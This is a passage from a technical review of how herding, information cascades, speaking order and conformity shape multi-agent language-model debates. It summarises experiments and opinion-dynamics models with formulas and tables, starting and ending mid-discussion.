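The model also predicts that cascades are fragile. A cascade is based on little more than a couple of signals, however many agents have joined it, so one new piece of public evidence can make the next agent use its own signal rather than follow the others.

### Where the model fits language models badly

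Language-model agents show each other reasons as well as choices. B can check A's working for mistakes, which agents in the economists' model cannot do. To that extent, a discussion resembles the version of the model in which everyone sees everyone's signals. But if B only restates A's argument, B's message adds no second signal. Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning itself strongly influences agents, so sharing it can prolong a cascade as well as break one.

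The economists' agents are also given their evidence before they see what others chose. A language model has to produce its evidence by working on the question, and an answer already in the prompt may change how it does that work, or whether it does it at all. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people copy more readily when they have to pay for their own information. The economists' agents also choose only once, whereas A can change its answer in round two if another agent persuades it. Finally, the calculation assumes that agents err independently, which is unlikely when they run on the same underlying model.

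Another difference is how agents weigh what they see. The theoretical model assumes that they follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested this assumption on nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then made a diagnosis, judged a legal case or classified an investment. The prompt stated that each clue and adviser was 66.7% reliable in the medical task, 55% in the legal one and 70% in the investment one. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each language model gave each source, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes.

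When one option was more probable, the models picked it in 85 to 100% of cases. In the medical and investment tasks, they gave too little weight to all the evidence. In the legal task, where the evidence was weakest, they gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers' decisions more than 1.55. If those weights are accurate, a single earlier choice counts for more than an agent's own evidence. B would then always follow A, and the cascade would start with the first speaker. A long queue of such agents would be right 55% of the time, compared with 59.9% if they weighed the evidence correctly.

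That is a small loss, and its cause is uncertain. Each level of reliability came with a different task, so the loss may have come from something about legal cases rather than from the weak evidence. The test was also easier than a real sequence because the prompt gave each adviser's reliability as if that adviser had decided alone. A model never had to work out that the third adviser might have copied the first two. In their own simulations of social learning, Arghal and colleagues also saw language models deviate from the theory in ways that suggest non-Bayesian reasoning.

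### A music market for language models

The closest large-scale test of cascades among language models involves songs. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several copies of this market, called worlds, side by side to see whether the same songs became hits in each, and often they didn't.

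Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 models and 48 new songs from an AI music generator. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. One after another, the agents looked at the titles, picked four songs, read the lyrics without hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each one.

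Each model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In eight of them, with weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In the other eight, with strong influence, the program also sorted the songs by that number. Across all models, there were 168,480 agents.

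To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world, $p_w(i)$, with its share in the independent world, $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the counts change nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. These ratios are only a rough comparison, because the divergence rises sharply when a song that hardly any agent chose independently becomes a hit.

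Hashemi's team tested how well the recommendations of the first 30 agents in each influence world predicted the choices of the other 690. In 12 of the 13 models under weak influence, and in all 13 under strong influence, these early recommendations predicted later choices better than the songs' popularity in the independent world did. Among people, this was true only under strong influence.

More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as much. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on tasks as simple as this one, but warn that harder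 tasks, social pressure and incentives could make them more susceptible.

The team also checked whether the cascades corrected themselves by comparing the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. The later half agreed better in 15 of the 16 human worlds, with the average correlation rising from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence. Among the models, some worlds moved closer to the independent ranking and others moved away from it, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The model results fit poorly with the theory's claim that cascades are fragile. However, the theory lets a cascade break when new evidence arrives, and the only new evidence in the agents' prompts was the growing counts. Popularity remained positively correlated with independent appeal in every population, and a longer run might still have corrected the remaining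 distortion.

The agents saw what others had chosen but exchanged no messages, so in that respect the experiment is closer to the economists' model than to an actual discussion. An agent that recommended a song because it was popular was herding, but it wasn't making a mistake, because there was no correct answer. The experiment therefore can't measure how much accuracy a group loses by herding.

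The comparison with people is also rough, because people listened to the songs, decided how many to try, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. They also strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, which most of the models did not. Part of what looks like human herding under strong influence may therefore be a habit of picking from the top. If so, the gap between how much the models follow others and how much people do is wider than the figures show. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could settle the comparison.

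How readily an agent follows others also depends on group size and subject. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running on a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, agents did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, they did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When 1 of 3 had, agents shared a post in favour of gun ownership 82% of the time and three other posts at most 23% of the time.

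The prompt told the agents to maximise engagement, which gave them a reason to favour popular posts, and they decided in simultaneous rounds. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will follow twenty peers at the rate measured with two.

### Changing who speaks first

The first-speaker effect is the extra influence an agent has on the outcome because it speaks early. Measuring it in an actual discussion requires keeping the agents and questions the same and changing only the speaking order. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) did this with teams of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. It tested ten pairings of weaker and stronger models, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and graduate-level knowledge. The agents took turns for four rounds, and the majority answer in the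 last round became the team's answer.

The strong agent spoke first in one arrangement and after both weak agents in the other. Xu and colleagues had also recorded each model's answer on its own, so they could tell where the two sides disagreed before the discussion and which side's answer the group adopted. They excluded cases where the group settled on a third answer. About 45% of the questions remained for this comparison.

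| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the strong agent prevailed | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Accuracy of the group | 68.78% | 66.43% |

On their own, the weak models averaged 41.29% accuracy and the strong ones 62.32%. Moving the strong agent from last place to first increased its influence by 21 percentage points but raised the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Since the influence figures cover 45% of the questions, the order changed whose answer the group adopted on about nine questions in a hundred. Accuracy rose by much less, so on many of those questions the strong agent's answer can't have been better than the one it replaced.

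The side that opened the discussion prevailed about 60% of the time, averaged over the arrangements in which the strong agent spoke first and last, whereas in a strict cascade it would always have prevailed. The strong agent lost a fifth of the disagreements when it spoke first. When it spoke last, it still won most of them, even though the two agents that had already answered together held a majority.

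The order mattered less when one model was clearly better. The strong agent's advantage from speaking first shrank by almost 4 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the ability gap. This may be because agents can partly recognise a better argument and are most easily swayed by order when the arguments are about equally good. The effect on accuracy showed no such pattern.

These results conflict less than they seem to with some courts' practice of letting junior judges vote first, because the theory's warning is about a leader who is barely better than the rest and whom everyone copies. Xu's strong models were 21 points better on average, and their teammates did not always follow them. The groups also did better than the strong model alone, by 6.5 points when it went first, so the weak agents seem to have contributed something. Their contribution is hard to measure because the groups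 were compared with a single answer from the strong model rather than with a reflection control.

A more basic limitation is that the 21 points combine the effect of speaking late with that of being outnumbered from the start. An agent that spoke last faced two earlier answers, which will often have matched because both weak agents were copies of one model. The weak agent that spoke second faced only one. Putting the strong agent in the middle would have helped to separate these effects. Xu and colleagues also did not run a simultaneous version. They show that one speaking order is better than another, but a blind first round might have beaten both.

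A designer often can't tell in advance which agent will be best on a given question. When Xu and colleagues told a strong agent that spoke last to be less agreeable, it regained part of its lost influence.

### Opening a debate on a contested topic

Speaking first also helps when there is only one other agent. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, assigned two agents opposite sides of a controversial topic and told each to convince the other. The study was mainly about the effects of rudeness, so one agent was abusive in many of the debates. The agent that spoke first won about 68% of the debates on Llama 3.1 405B, 66% on GPT-OSS 120B, and 58 to 62% on Mistral 24B. It made little difference whether that agent argued for or against.

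Here the second speaker faces only one prior message, so the opener's advantage can't come from outnumbering the second speaker. Part of it may come from the speaking order itself, because the second speaker gets the first chance to give in. If both agents were equally likely to give in at every turn, and debates averaged eight or nine messages, as the polite ones did, the opener would win about 54% of the time. The observed advantage is larger than that, but the chance of giving in probably changes as a debate goes on. The agents also argued assigned sides rather than their own opinions, so the result concerns persuasion more than the loss of independent evidence.

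An early advantage doesn't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discuss US politics, with opening statements, ten rounds of debate and closing statements. They tried all six speaking orders, and another model scored how much each statement agreed with a given position. Speaking order significantly affected the scores on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further to the right if the Republican spoke first and further to the left if the Democrat did. This difference had largely disappeared by the closing statements.

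The ten rounds alone may not have removed the difference, because the closing prompt also had an effect. When Bandaru and colleagues announced that the debate was ending, the agents' attitudes moved more than when they ran another ordinary round instead. Most discussions in the literature are far shorter than this one, and a program that stops as soon as the agents agree may stop while the first speaker's influence is still at its strongest. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also found order effects when models judged everyday moral dilemmas.

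Speaking first hardly affected the result in *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents negotiate meeting times. The first speaker often sets the terms by proposing some slots and ruling out others, but the average cost above the best possible schedule was 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the rest, and the difference was not significant. Speaking first mattered mainly for privacy. Speaking order may have had little effect on cost because an agent with a clash in its own calendar has a firm reason to refuse a proposed time, unlike an agent unsure about an exam question.

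### When the last answer in the list wins

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, that the last answer has the most influence. They concern the order in which a program lists independently written answers in a prompt. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* varied this order without changing the answers.

In the most extreme test, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each of three logic puzzles. They gave all 80 to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured how often it then answered correctly.

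| Puzzle | Correct solutions first, incorrect last | Incorrect first, correct last | Alternating, ending with an incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of vehicles | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 78% | 14% |

A model that judged the solutions on their merits would do equally well in all three columns. The effect also appeared in short lists. On the vehicle puzzle, the model was right every time after reading one correct solution, 6% of the time when an incorrect one followed it, and 94% of the time when another correct one came after that. Even after 40 correct solutions, five to ten incorrect ones at the end were enough to bring accuracy down to about half.

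The effect was smaller in ordinary debates with ten agents, especially for better models. Listing the correct answers last raised Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 64.0% on logical deduction, but GPT-4o-mini only from 87.2% to 90.4%. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. According to one sentence in the paper, the gains came from listing the correct answers first, but the figures show that they came from listing them last.

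This trick can't be used directly, because it requires knowing which answers are correct. The paper therefore proposes placing the answer that agrees best with the others at the end. This raised accuracy for most of the models, usually by a few points. It also gives extra weight to a view that most agents already hold, which helps only if the majority tends to be right.

Speaking first and being listed last can both be an advantage, for different reasons. Xu and colleagues, who cite the listing experiments, point out that changing the speaking order affects what the later agents write. When A speaks first, B and C read its answer before writing their own, so A's influence reaches the end of the discussion through their messages as well as its own. When a program only rearranges finished answers, the agents have not yet influenced each other, and the model that reads the answers seems to favour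 whichever comes last.

Both effects can occur in the same turn-taking discussion. When C writes its first answer, A's message is the oldest in the prompt and B's is the most recent. If C favours recent messages, it leans towards B's answer, but that answer may already repeat A's. A preference for recent messages could also help explain why the strong agent still won most disagreements when it spoke last, since its message was the most recent when the weak agents began round two. No experiment has separated the two effects in such a discussion, and the two sets of experiments used different models.

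In simultaneous rounds, a program can shuffle the list of answers for each reader so that no agent is always in the favoured position. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* found that random order was no more accurate than a fixed one, so shuffling spreads the bias without removing it. In a turn-taking discussion, shuffling the list would not spread influence evenly, because the second agent had already read the first agent's answer before writing its own.

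## Experiments that compare turn-taking with simultaneous rounds

Xu's team changed which agent spoke first, but its agents always took turns. Researchers can isolate the effect of turn-taking by giving the same agents the same questions in both sequential and simultaneous discussions. Few have done so, and the most detailed comparison uses moral dilemmas that have no correct answers.

### ChatEval's 80 questions

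ChatEval, the panel of agents that judges chatbot answers, provided an early comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. A verdict, either for one answer or for a tie, counted as correct if it matched the majority of three human annotators. The comparison used only 80 questions, and its agents ran on GPT-3.5.

In the first version of the ChatEval paper, from August 2023, three agents discussed each question for two rounds. One-by-one, the turn-taking scheme, scored 60% and both simultaneous schemes scored 55%, so Chan and colleagues called one-by-one "more effective". The lead was four questions, and the margin of error on each score is about 11 percentage points. Elsewhere in the same version, one-by-one scores 62.5%, apparently with the same settings. Summaries that describe turn-taking as ChatEval's best scheme are probably based on this version.

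Chan and colleagues dropped this claim from the version published in 2024. After varying the number of agents and rounds, they found that all three schemes reached a peak accuracy between 60.0% and 62.5%, or 48 to 50 correct verdicts. The scheme with a summariser improved most steadily as the discussion grew, perhaps because summaries keep the prompts short. The other two did not clearly improve with more rounds.

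The published version also compares discussion with averaging the judgements of agents that had different roles and never read each other's answers. On GPT-3.5, averaging scored 55.5% and a one-by-one discussion between two agents scored 60.0%, a gain of about four questions. On GPT-4 the scores were 61.5% and 63.8%, a gain of about two. The human annotators matched the majority only 71.7% of the time on average, which leaves little room for one scheme to score much higher than another. None of these figures measure how often the agents agreed on a wrong verdict.

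### A thousand contested dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen posted their much larger comparison in October 2025 and have since revised it. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most from a set of 3,272. Each agent blamed the poster, the other party, both or neither, or replied that it needed more information.

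The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were prompted to treat the correct verdict as the "number one priority" and not to switch to an incorrect one just for the sake of consensus. A discussion ended when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

In simultaneous rounds, Claude and GPT agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas. Each model gave its verdict without access to the other's, so this figure is a baseline for how often the two agree without influencing each other. GPT and Gemini agreed immediately on 53.6%, and Claude and Gemini on about half.

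After first answering without seeing its partner's verdict, GPT changed its own on only 3.1% of the dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. In the same pairings, Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of the dilemmas and Gemini on 41.2%. On the dilemmas where Claude and GPT initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT 9%. The final verdicts therefore largely resembled GPT's, which blamed the other party alone in roughly four out of five dilemmas.

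Under turn-taking, the same pair behaved very differently.

| Claude and GPT | Agreement in the first round |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 66.1% |
| Claude first, GPT second | nearly 90% |
| GPT first, Claude second | about 40% |

When GPT spoke second, agreement was about 24 percentage points above the blind baseline. If GPT still agreed wherever it would have agreed blind, it must have adopted Claude's verdict in about 70% of the remaining cases. Roughly a quarter of the first-round agreements would then have occurred only because GPT had read Claude's answer, and a transcript doesn't show which ones.

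Another set of results makes it unlikely that GPT reached these verdicts independently. The researchers also gave each model every dilemma three times without any debate. Claude's blind verdicts in its discussions with GPT matched its solo verdicts about 77% of the time, and GPT, speaking second, agreed with Claude more often than that. The solo prompt was worded differently, which may account for some of Claude's inconsistency, but even a second Claude answering blind would probably not have matched the first 90% of the time.

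### Why agreement can fall below the baseline

The 40% agreement rate is harder to explain. If Claude had ignored GPT's verdict, the two should still have agreed on about two thirds of the dilemmas, and any tendency to follow GPT would have raised that share. With 1,000 dilemmas, chance could account for only a few percentage points of the difference. Claude must therefore often have rejected a verdict that it would have given on its own.

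Claude may have taken the word "debate" as a request to find fault with the previous speaker. GPT usually blamed only the other party, so Claude could object by pointing to something the author had also done wrong, which isn't hard to find in a contested quarrel. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not test this explanation.

The turn-taking prompt may also have had some effect, because it tells an agent that it will go second and see the other's verdict. Framing can change verdicts a great deal. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of the dilemmas when it answered alone, but in about 51% in the first round of simultaneous debates, before it had read any other agent's answer. But Claude's and GPT's verdicts changed much less between these settings, so a difference in wording probably doesn't explain a drop of 26 points. Running the turn-taking prompt with GPT's message removed would show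 whether it does.

Low agreement does not show that agents formed their opinions independently. An agent that takes the opposite side because of what it has read depends on the earlier message as much as an agent that copies it. Both turn-taking orders are therefore worse than the blind round for getting two separate opinions, even though one produces more agreement and the other less.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran turn-taking discussions among all three models, which reached consensus on nearly every dilemma. When Claude spoke first, all three agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, regardless of the order of the other two. Only Claude had given its verdict without seeing another model's, so the matching verdicts were not independent, even though the models came from three companies. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with a verdict blaming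 only the other party. This tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. The researchers ran simultaneous discussions only in pairs, so there are no simultaneous three-model discussions to compare with these results.

### Measuring inertia and conformity

To separate an agent's attachment to its own verdict from the influence of others, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates. For each possible verdict $v$, agent $m$ has a score in round $r$ of dilemma $d$:

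$$s_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n_v^{\text{within}}.$$

The first two terms account for the agent's general preference for a verdict and for how well the verdict fits the dilemma. The third, inertia, applies only if the agent gave the same verdict in the previous round. The last two measure conformity by counting how often the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and how many agents have already given it in the current one. Under a simultaneous protocol, the last count is always zero.

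The scores become probabilities through

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}.$$

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in the variable multiplies the odds of a verdict. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means the agent tends to avoid the verdict. The table includes DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that the researchers added in a further set of debates. They reported its coefficients as logarithms, which are converted here to odds ratios.

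| Odds ratio for | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own verdict in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 | 9.87 |
| Each occurrence in earlier rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Each occurrence in the current round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 | 0.50 |

Suppose an agent would otherwise be equally likely to give either of two verdicts. If one other agent has already chosen the first verdict in the current round, the probability that the agent also chooses it is 90% for GPT, 84% for Gemini, 51% for Claude and 33% for DeepSeek. Turn-taking therefore doesn't make all models conform. The earlier verdict had almost no effect on Claude on average, and it made DeepSeek slightly more likely to choose the other verdict.

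The ratios also help explain why GPT was the agent most likely to keep its own verdict in simultaneous rounds but the most likely to follow its partner's in turn-taking. After a blind first round, the ratio is 8.31 in favour of GPT's own verdict and only 1.30 in favour of its partner's. When GPT speaks second in the first round of a turn-taking discussion, it has no earlier verdict of its own, so inertia has no effect and only the ratio of 9.20 in favour of its partner's verdict applies.

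This suggests that recording an independent opinion in a blind answer makes some models less likely to change it. However, many of the turn-taking discussions ended in the first round, so much of the evidence on how GPT responds to verdicts from the same round comes from cases where it had not yet given a verdict of its own. The data can't fully separate the effects of these two conditions.

Claude's average ratio of 1.03 also implies that its agreement with GPT should have stayed close to the 66.1% baseline, but it fell to 40%. These two percentages give a ratio of roughly 0.34. The average comes from a single coefficient that pools Claude's responses to different partners, in different rounds and in groups of two and three, so it can miss a strong reaction to one partner in the first round.

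Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried more complex versions of the equation. One allowed inertia and conformity to interact and fitted the data better, and another allowed for differences between individual debates. In both, Claude's ratio for current verdicts fell to about 0.82, which is slightly contrary but still far from 0.34. The differences between the models changed little.

### Shared reasons and other limits

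The agents' stated reasons also became more similar when they reached agreement. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tagged each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. In simultaneous discussions where Claude and GPT first disagreed and later agreed, the overlap rose from 0.345 to 0.453. Where they never agreed, it rose only from 0.286 to 0.304. The pattern was generally the same in turn-taking discussions.

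When agents give similar explanations, we can't tell whether an agent was persuaded by a peer or copied it. Batra's team found that an agent often settles on a peer's answer before writing any reasoning. The agent may then simply reuse the reasons that came with that answer.

Instructions also affected how often agents agreed, though the researchers tested this only in simultaneous rounds. When the prompt gave consensus the same weight as correctness, the share of discussions without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. Consensus therefore increased for two of the three pairs, although the paper's text states that it did not. When the prompt told agents to convince their opponent, all three pairs agreed less often. If two studies word their prompts differently, the effect of the wording could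 therefore be mistaken for an effect of the protocol.

The most important limitation is that the dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether GPT's verdicts got better or worse when it followed Claude. The researchers also chose the posts that divided people most, where an agent has little reason to insist on its first verdict. Questions with checkable answers might produce less conformity, although Xu's team found that speaking order matters on benchmark questions too.

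Each experiment ran only once, which matters less for averages over 1,000 dilemmas than for individual verdicts. The models are a bigger concern because all are now old and none used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer models may behave differently.

### Four ways to discuss inflation

Zargari Marandi's experiment on forecasting core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was posted in March 2026. It is smaller but measures convergence directly. Each condition had 100 runs, covering 20 world events with five random seeds each. The larger data set behind the study includes events such as the 2016 wildfire that halted oil production around Fort McMurray, Canada.

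Two of the three models had about 3 billion parameters and the third had about 21 billion. In all conditions, the agent's model wrote two drafts at every turn, and a separate judge model kept the better one.

Agents read only the current round in the within-round condition and only the previous one in the cross-round condition. The rank-adaptive condition followed the cross-round rules, but after the first round the judge ranked the agents, gave higher-scoring agents a better chance of speaking early, and silenced the lowest-ranked one. In the no-interaction condition, agents answered twice without reading each other's answers.

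Besides references to peers, Zargari Marandi measured how much the agents' vocabulary differed and how far their forecasts moved together. The last measure, called consensus formation, uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the agents' forecasts in the first and final rounds:

$$C = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{final}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{first}}}\right).$$

It is 1 if the agents end with identical forecasts and 0 if their disagreement stays the same or grows.

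| Condition | Peer references | Difference in vocabulary | Consensus formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive cross-round | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | not applicable | 0.717 | 0.325 |

Agents that read each other's messages used more similar vocabulary than those that didn't, whichever protocol they followed. Consensus formation was significantly higher in the rank-adaptive condition than in the other three. None of the three measures differed significantly between the within-round condition, which is the closest to turn-taking, and the cross-round condition, which is the closest to simultaneous discussion.

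The two protocols may still differ in how much convergence they produce. The consensus formation measure starts from the disagreement left at the end of the first round, and by then the later speakers in the within-round condition had already read other forecasts. If B and C had copied A immediately, the measure would have missed the whole effect. The first round is also where Sachdeva and van Nuenen found the largest difference between protocols.

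The no-interaction agents scored 0.325 despite having no contact, because forecasts vary at random from one round to the next and the formula counts every decrease in variance but sets every increase to zero. The average score is therefore positive even if no agents converge. Compared with this baseline, the cross-round agents hardly converged, and the difference of 0.034 was not significant.

Silencing an agent probably explains much of the rank-adaptive result. The new speaking order can't have contributed much, because agents in this condition don't see each other's current messages. Silencing an agent, however, also removes its forecast from the final round. Suppose three agents forecast effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points. If the judge silences the third and the other two repeat their forecasts, consensus formation is about 0.98 even though no agent has changed its forecast.

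The significance tests also treat five runs on the same event as separate observations. With only 20 events, the evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

Zargari Marandi recommends the rank-adaptive protocol when consensus is the goal. The experiment does not show that the protocol improves forecasts, because its measure gives agreement on an effect of +0.2 points the same score as agreement on −0.2. The forecasts would also be difficult to check for accuracy, since monthly inflation figures reflect many events at once and don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

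### Few comparisons with right answers

In their review, Motger and colleagues cite three other studies that directly compare speaking arrangements. They report that two found agents depended less on one another in simultaneous discussion and diversity was preserved, while the third examined accuracy and the amount of text the models processed. Their search for studies ended in July 2025, so these comparisons also predate the current generation of models.

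Other experiments that resemble tests of the two protocols vary something else. Becker compared Yin's four layouts on tasks that include strategic and ethical questions. Layouts that restricted information led to slower agreement but similar performance. Becker concluded that full visibility is often preferable because it saves computation. The finding could equally support hiding some messages, since it suggests that agents can keep their disagreements for longer without losing quality. But all the layouts used turn-taking, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a blind first round.

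*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared both protocols, but on creative work. Five agents proposed scientific ideas, wrote essays and poems, and solved practical problems with household objects. Under both one-by-one and simultaneous-talk, debate raised the quality of the results, as scored by another model, but reduced their variety. When the number of debate rounds rose from one to five on the scientific task, the quality score increased from 69.9 to 78.0, while the effective number of distinct ideas across separate debates fell from 2.54 to 2.38. Hiding the current round's messages evidently doesn't prevent this loss of variety, but creative tasks have no correct answer, so agents can't reach a false consensus on them.

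*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used more recent models and puzzles with known solutions. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. The main team combined GPT-5-nano, a Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent first solved the whole puzzle alone. The agents then took turns arguing about one character at a time, and each could revise its answer before the team moved on to the next character.

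Wu and colleagues found that the ability and diversity of the models mattered most, and that "debate order" had little effect. Debate order here means the order in which the agents discuss the characters, which was either fixed or agreed among the agents, not whether they speak in turn or simultaneously. Because every agent begins with a blind answer, the experiment also can't show what happens when turn-taking starts from the first message.

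These puzzles would make a good test of the two protocols. Researchers could remove the initial solo answers for some groups and have others write all their arguments simultaneously, then compare how often each group is right and how often it is unanimously wrong.

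## Why simultaneous discussions also converge

Simultaneous rounds delay the agents' influence on one another by one round but don't prevent it. Once every agent can read all the blind answers, the whole group may shift in the same direction at once.

### Opinions as repeated averages

Groups can converge without any reasoning at all. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member of a group holds a number, such as the probability that a certain answer is right. In every round, all members move part of the way towards the others' previous numbers:

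$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j} \bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr).$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is the opinion of member $i$ after $k$ exchanges, the sum runs over the members that $i$ can see, and $\varepsilon$ determines how far each member moves.

Suppose agents A, B and C initially assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the same answer, all see each other's probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. A lowers its probability by a quarter of its distance from B, which is 0.075, and a quarter of its distance from C, which is 0.15, and ends at 0.675.

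The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a persistent pull towards each member's initial opinion:

$$x_i(k+1) = \lambda\Bigl[x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j} \bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr)\Bigr] + (1-\lambda)\,x_i(0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the DeGroot model again. The table uses $\lambda = 0.8$, so the initial opinion has a weight of one fifth in every round.

| | Blind answer | After one exchange | After two | Eventually |
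|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot: A | 0.900 | 0.675 | 0.619 | 0.600 |
| DeGroot: B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| DeGroot: C | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.581 | 0.600 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen: A | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.684 | 0.675 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen: B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen: C | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.525 |

In the DeGroot model, C starts out thinking the answer is probably wrong, but after one exchange all three agents favour it. Nobody has contributed a new fact, and the group's average opinion has stayed at 0.6. If the agents had started at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, they would have agreed just as quickly that the answer was wrong. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a quarter of the original disagreement remains forever, but C still changes sides after the second exchange.

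Both models update opinions only by averaging, so every opinion stays within the range of the initial ones, which is 0.3 to 0.9 in this example.

### Opinions that leave the initial range

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* tested that limit on groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent named the five most likely diseases and gave each a probability. The agents first answered without seeing each other's answers, then updated five times, each time reading their own previous answer and one neighbour's.

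On Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial value in 77% of the 30 runs, compared with 23% on Qwen3-32B and 27% on gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the agents all started with a probability of about 0.60 for COVID and reached 0.93, which averaging their initial opinions could not produce.

The paper's explanation is that each agent also has a hidden "anchor", $b_i$, a belief of its own that does not appear in its first answer but keeps pulling on later ones. This adds a term to the DeGroot update:

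$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \alpha \sum_{j} \bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr) + \beta_i\bigl(b_i - x_i(k)\bigr).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly neighbours pull on an agent's opinion, and $\beta_i$ sets how strongly the agent's anchor does. If an agent's anchor is 0.95, its opinion can rise towards 0.95 even if every agent started at 0.60.

The researchers can't observe the anchors, so they estimated them from the recorded opinions. Adding free parameters nearly always improves a model's fit, so they also used anchors estimated from two runs of a case to predict a third. On Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how opinions moved, compared with about 5% for either averaging model. On Qwen it did no better overall than averaging, and on gpt-oss it did much worse. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one language model and ten diseases.

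Agents may also become more confident because they treat agreement as new evidence. If two options are initially equally likely and three people with independent evidence each reach 60%, combining their evidence correctly gives 77%. But three copies of one model that have read the same list of symptoms have little or no independent evidence to combine. The experiment had no reflection control, so the agents might also have become more confident just from being asked again. Llama's extra confidence did not make it more accurate. Its groups finally favoured the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

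### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

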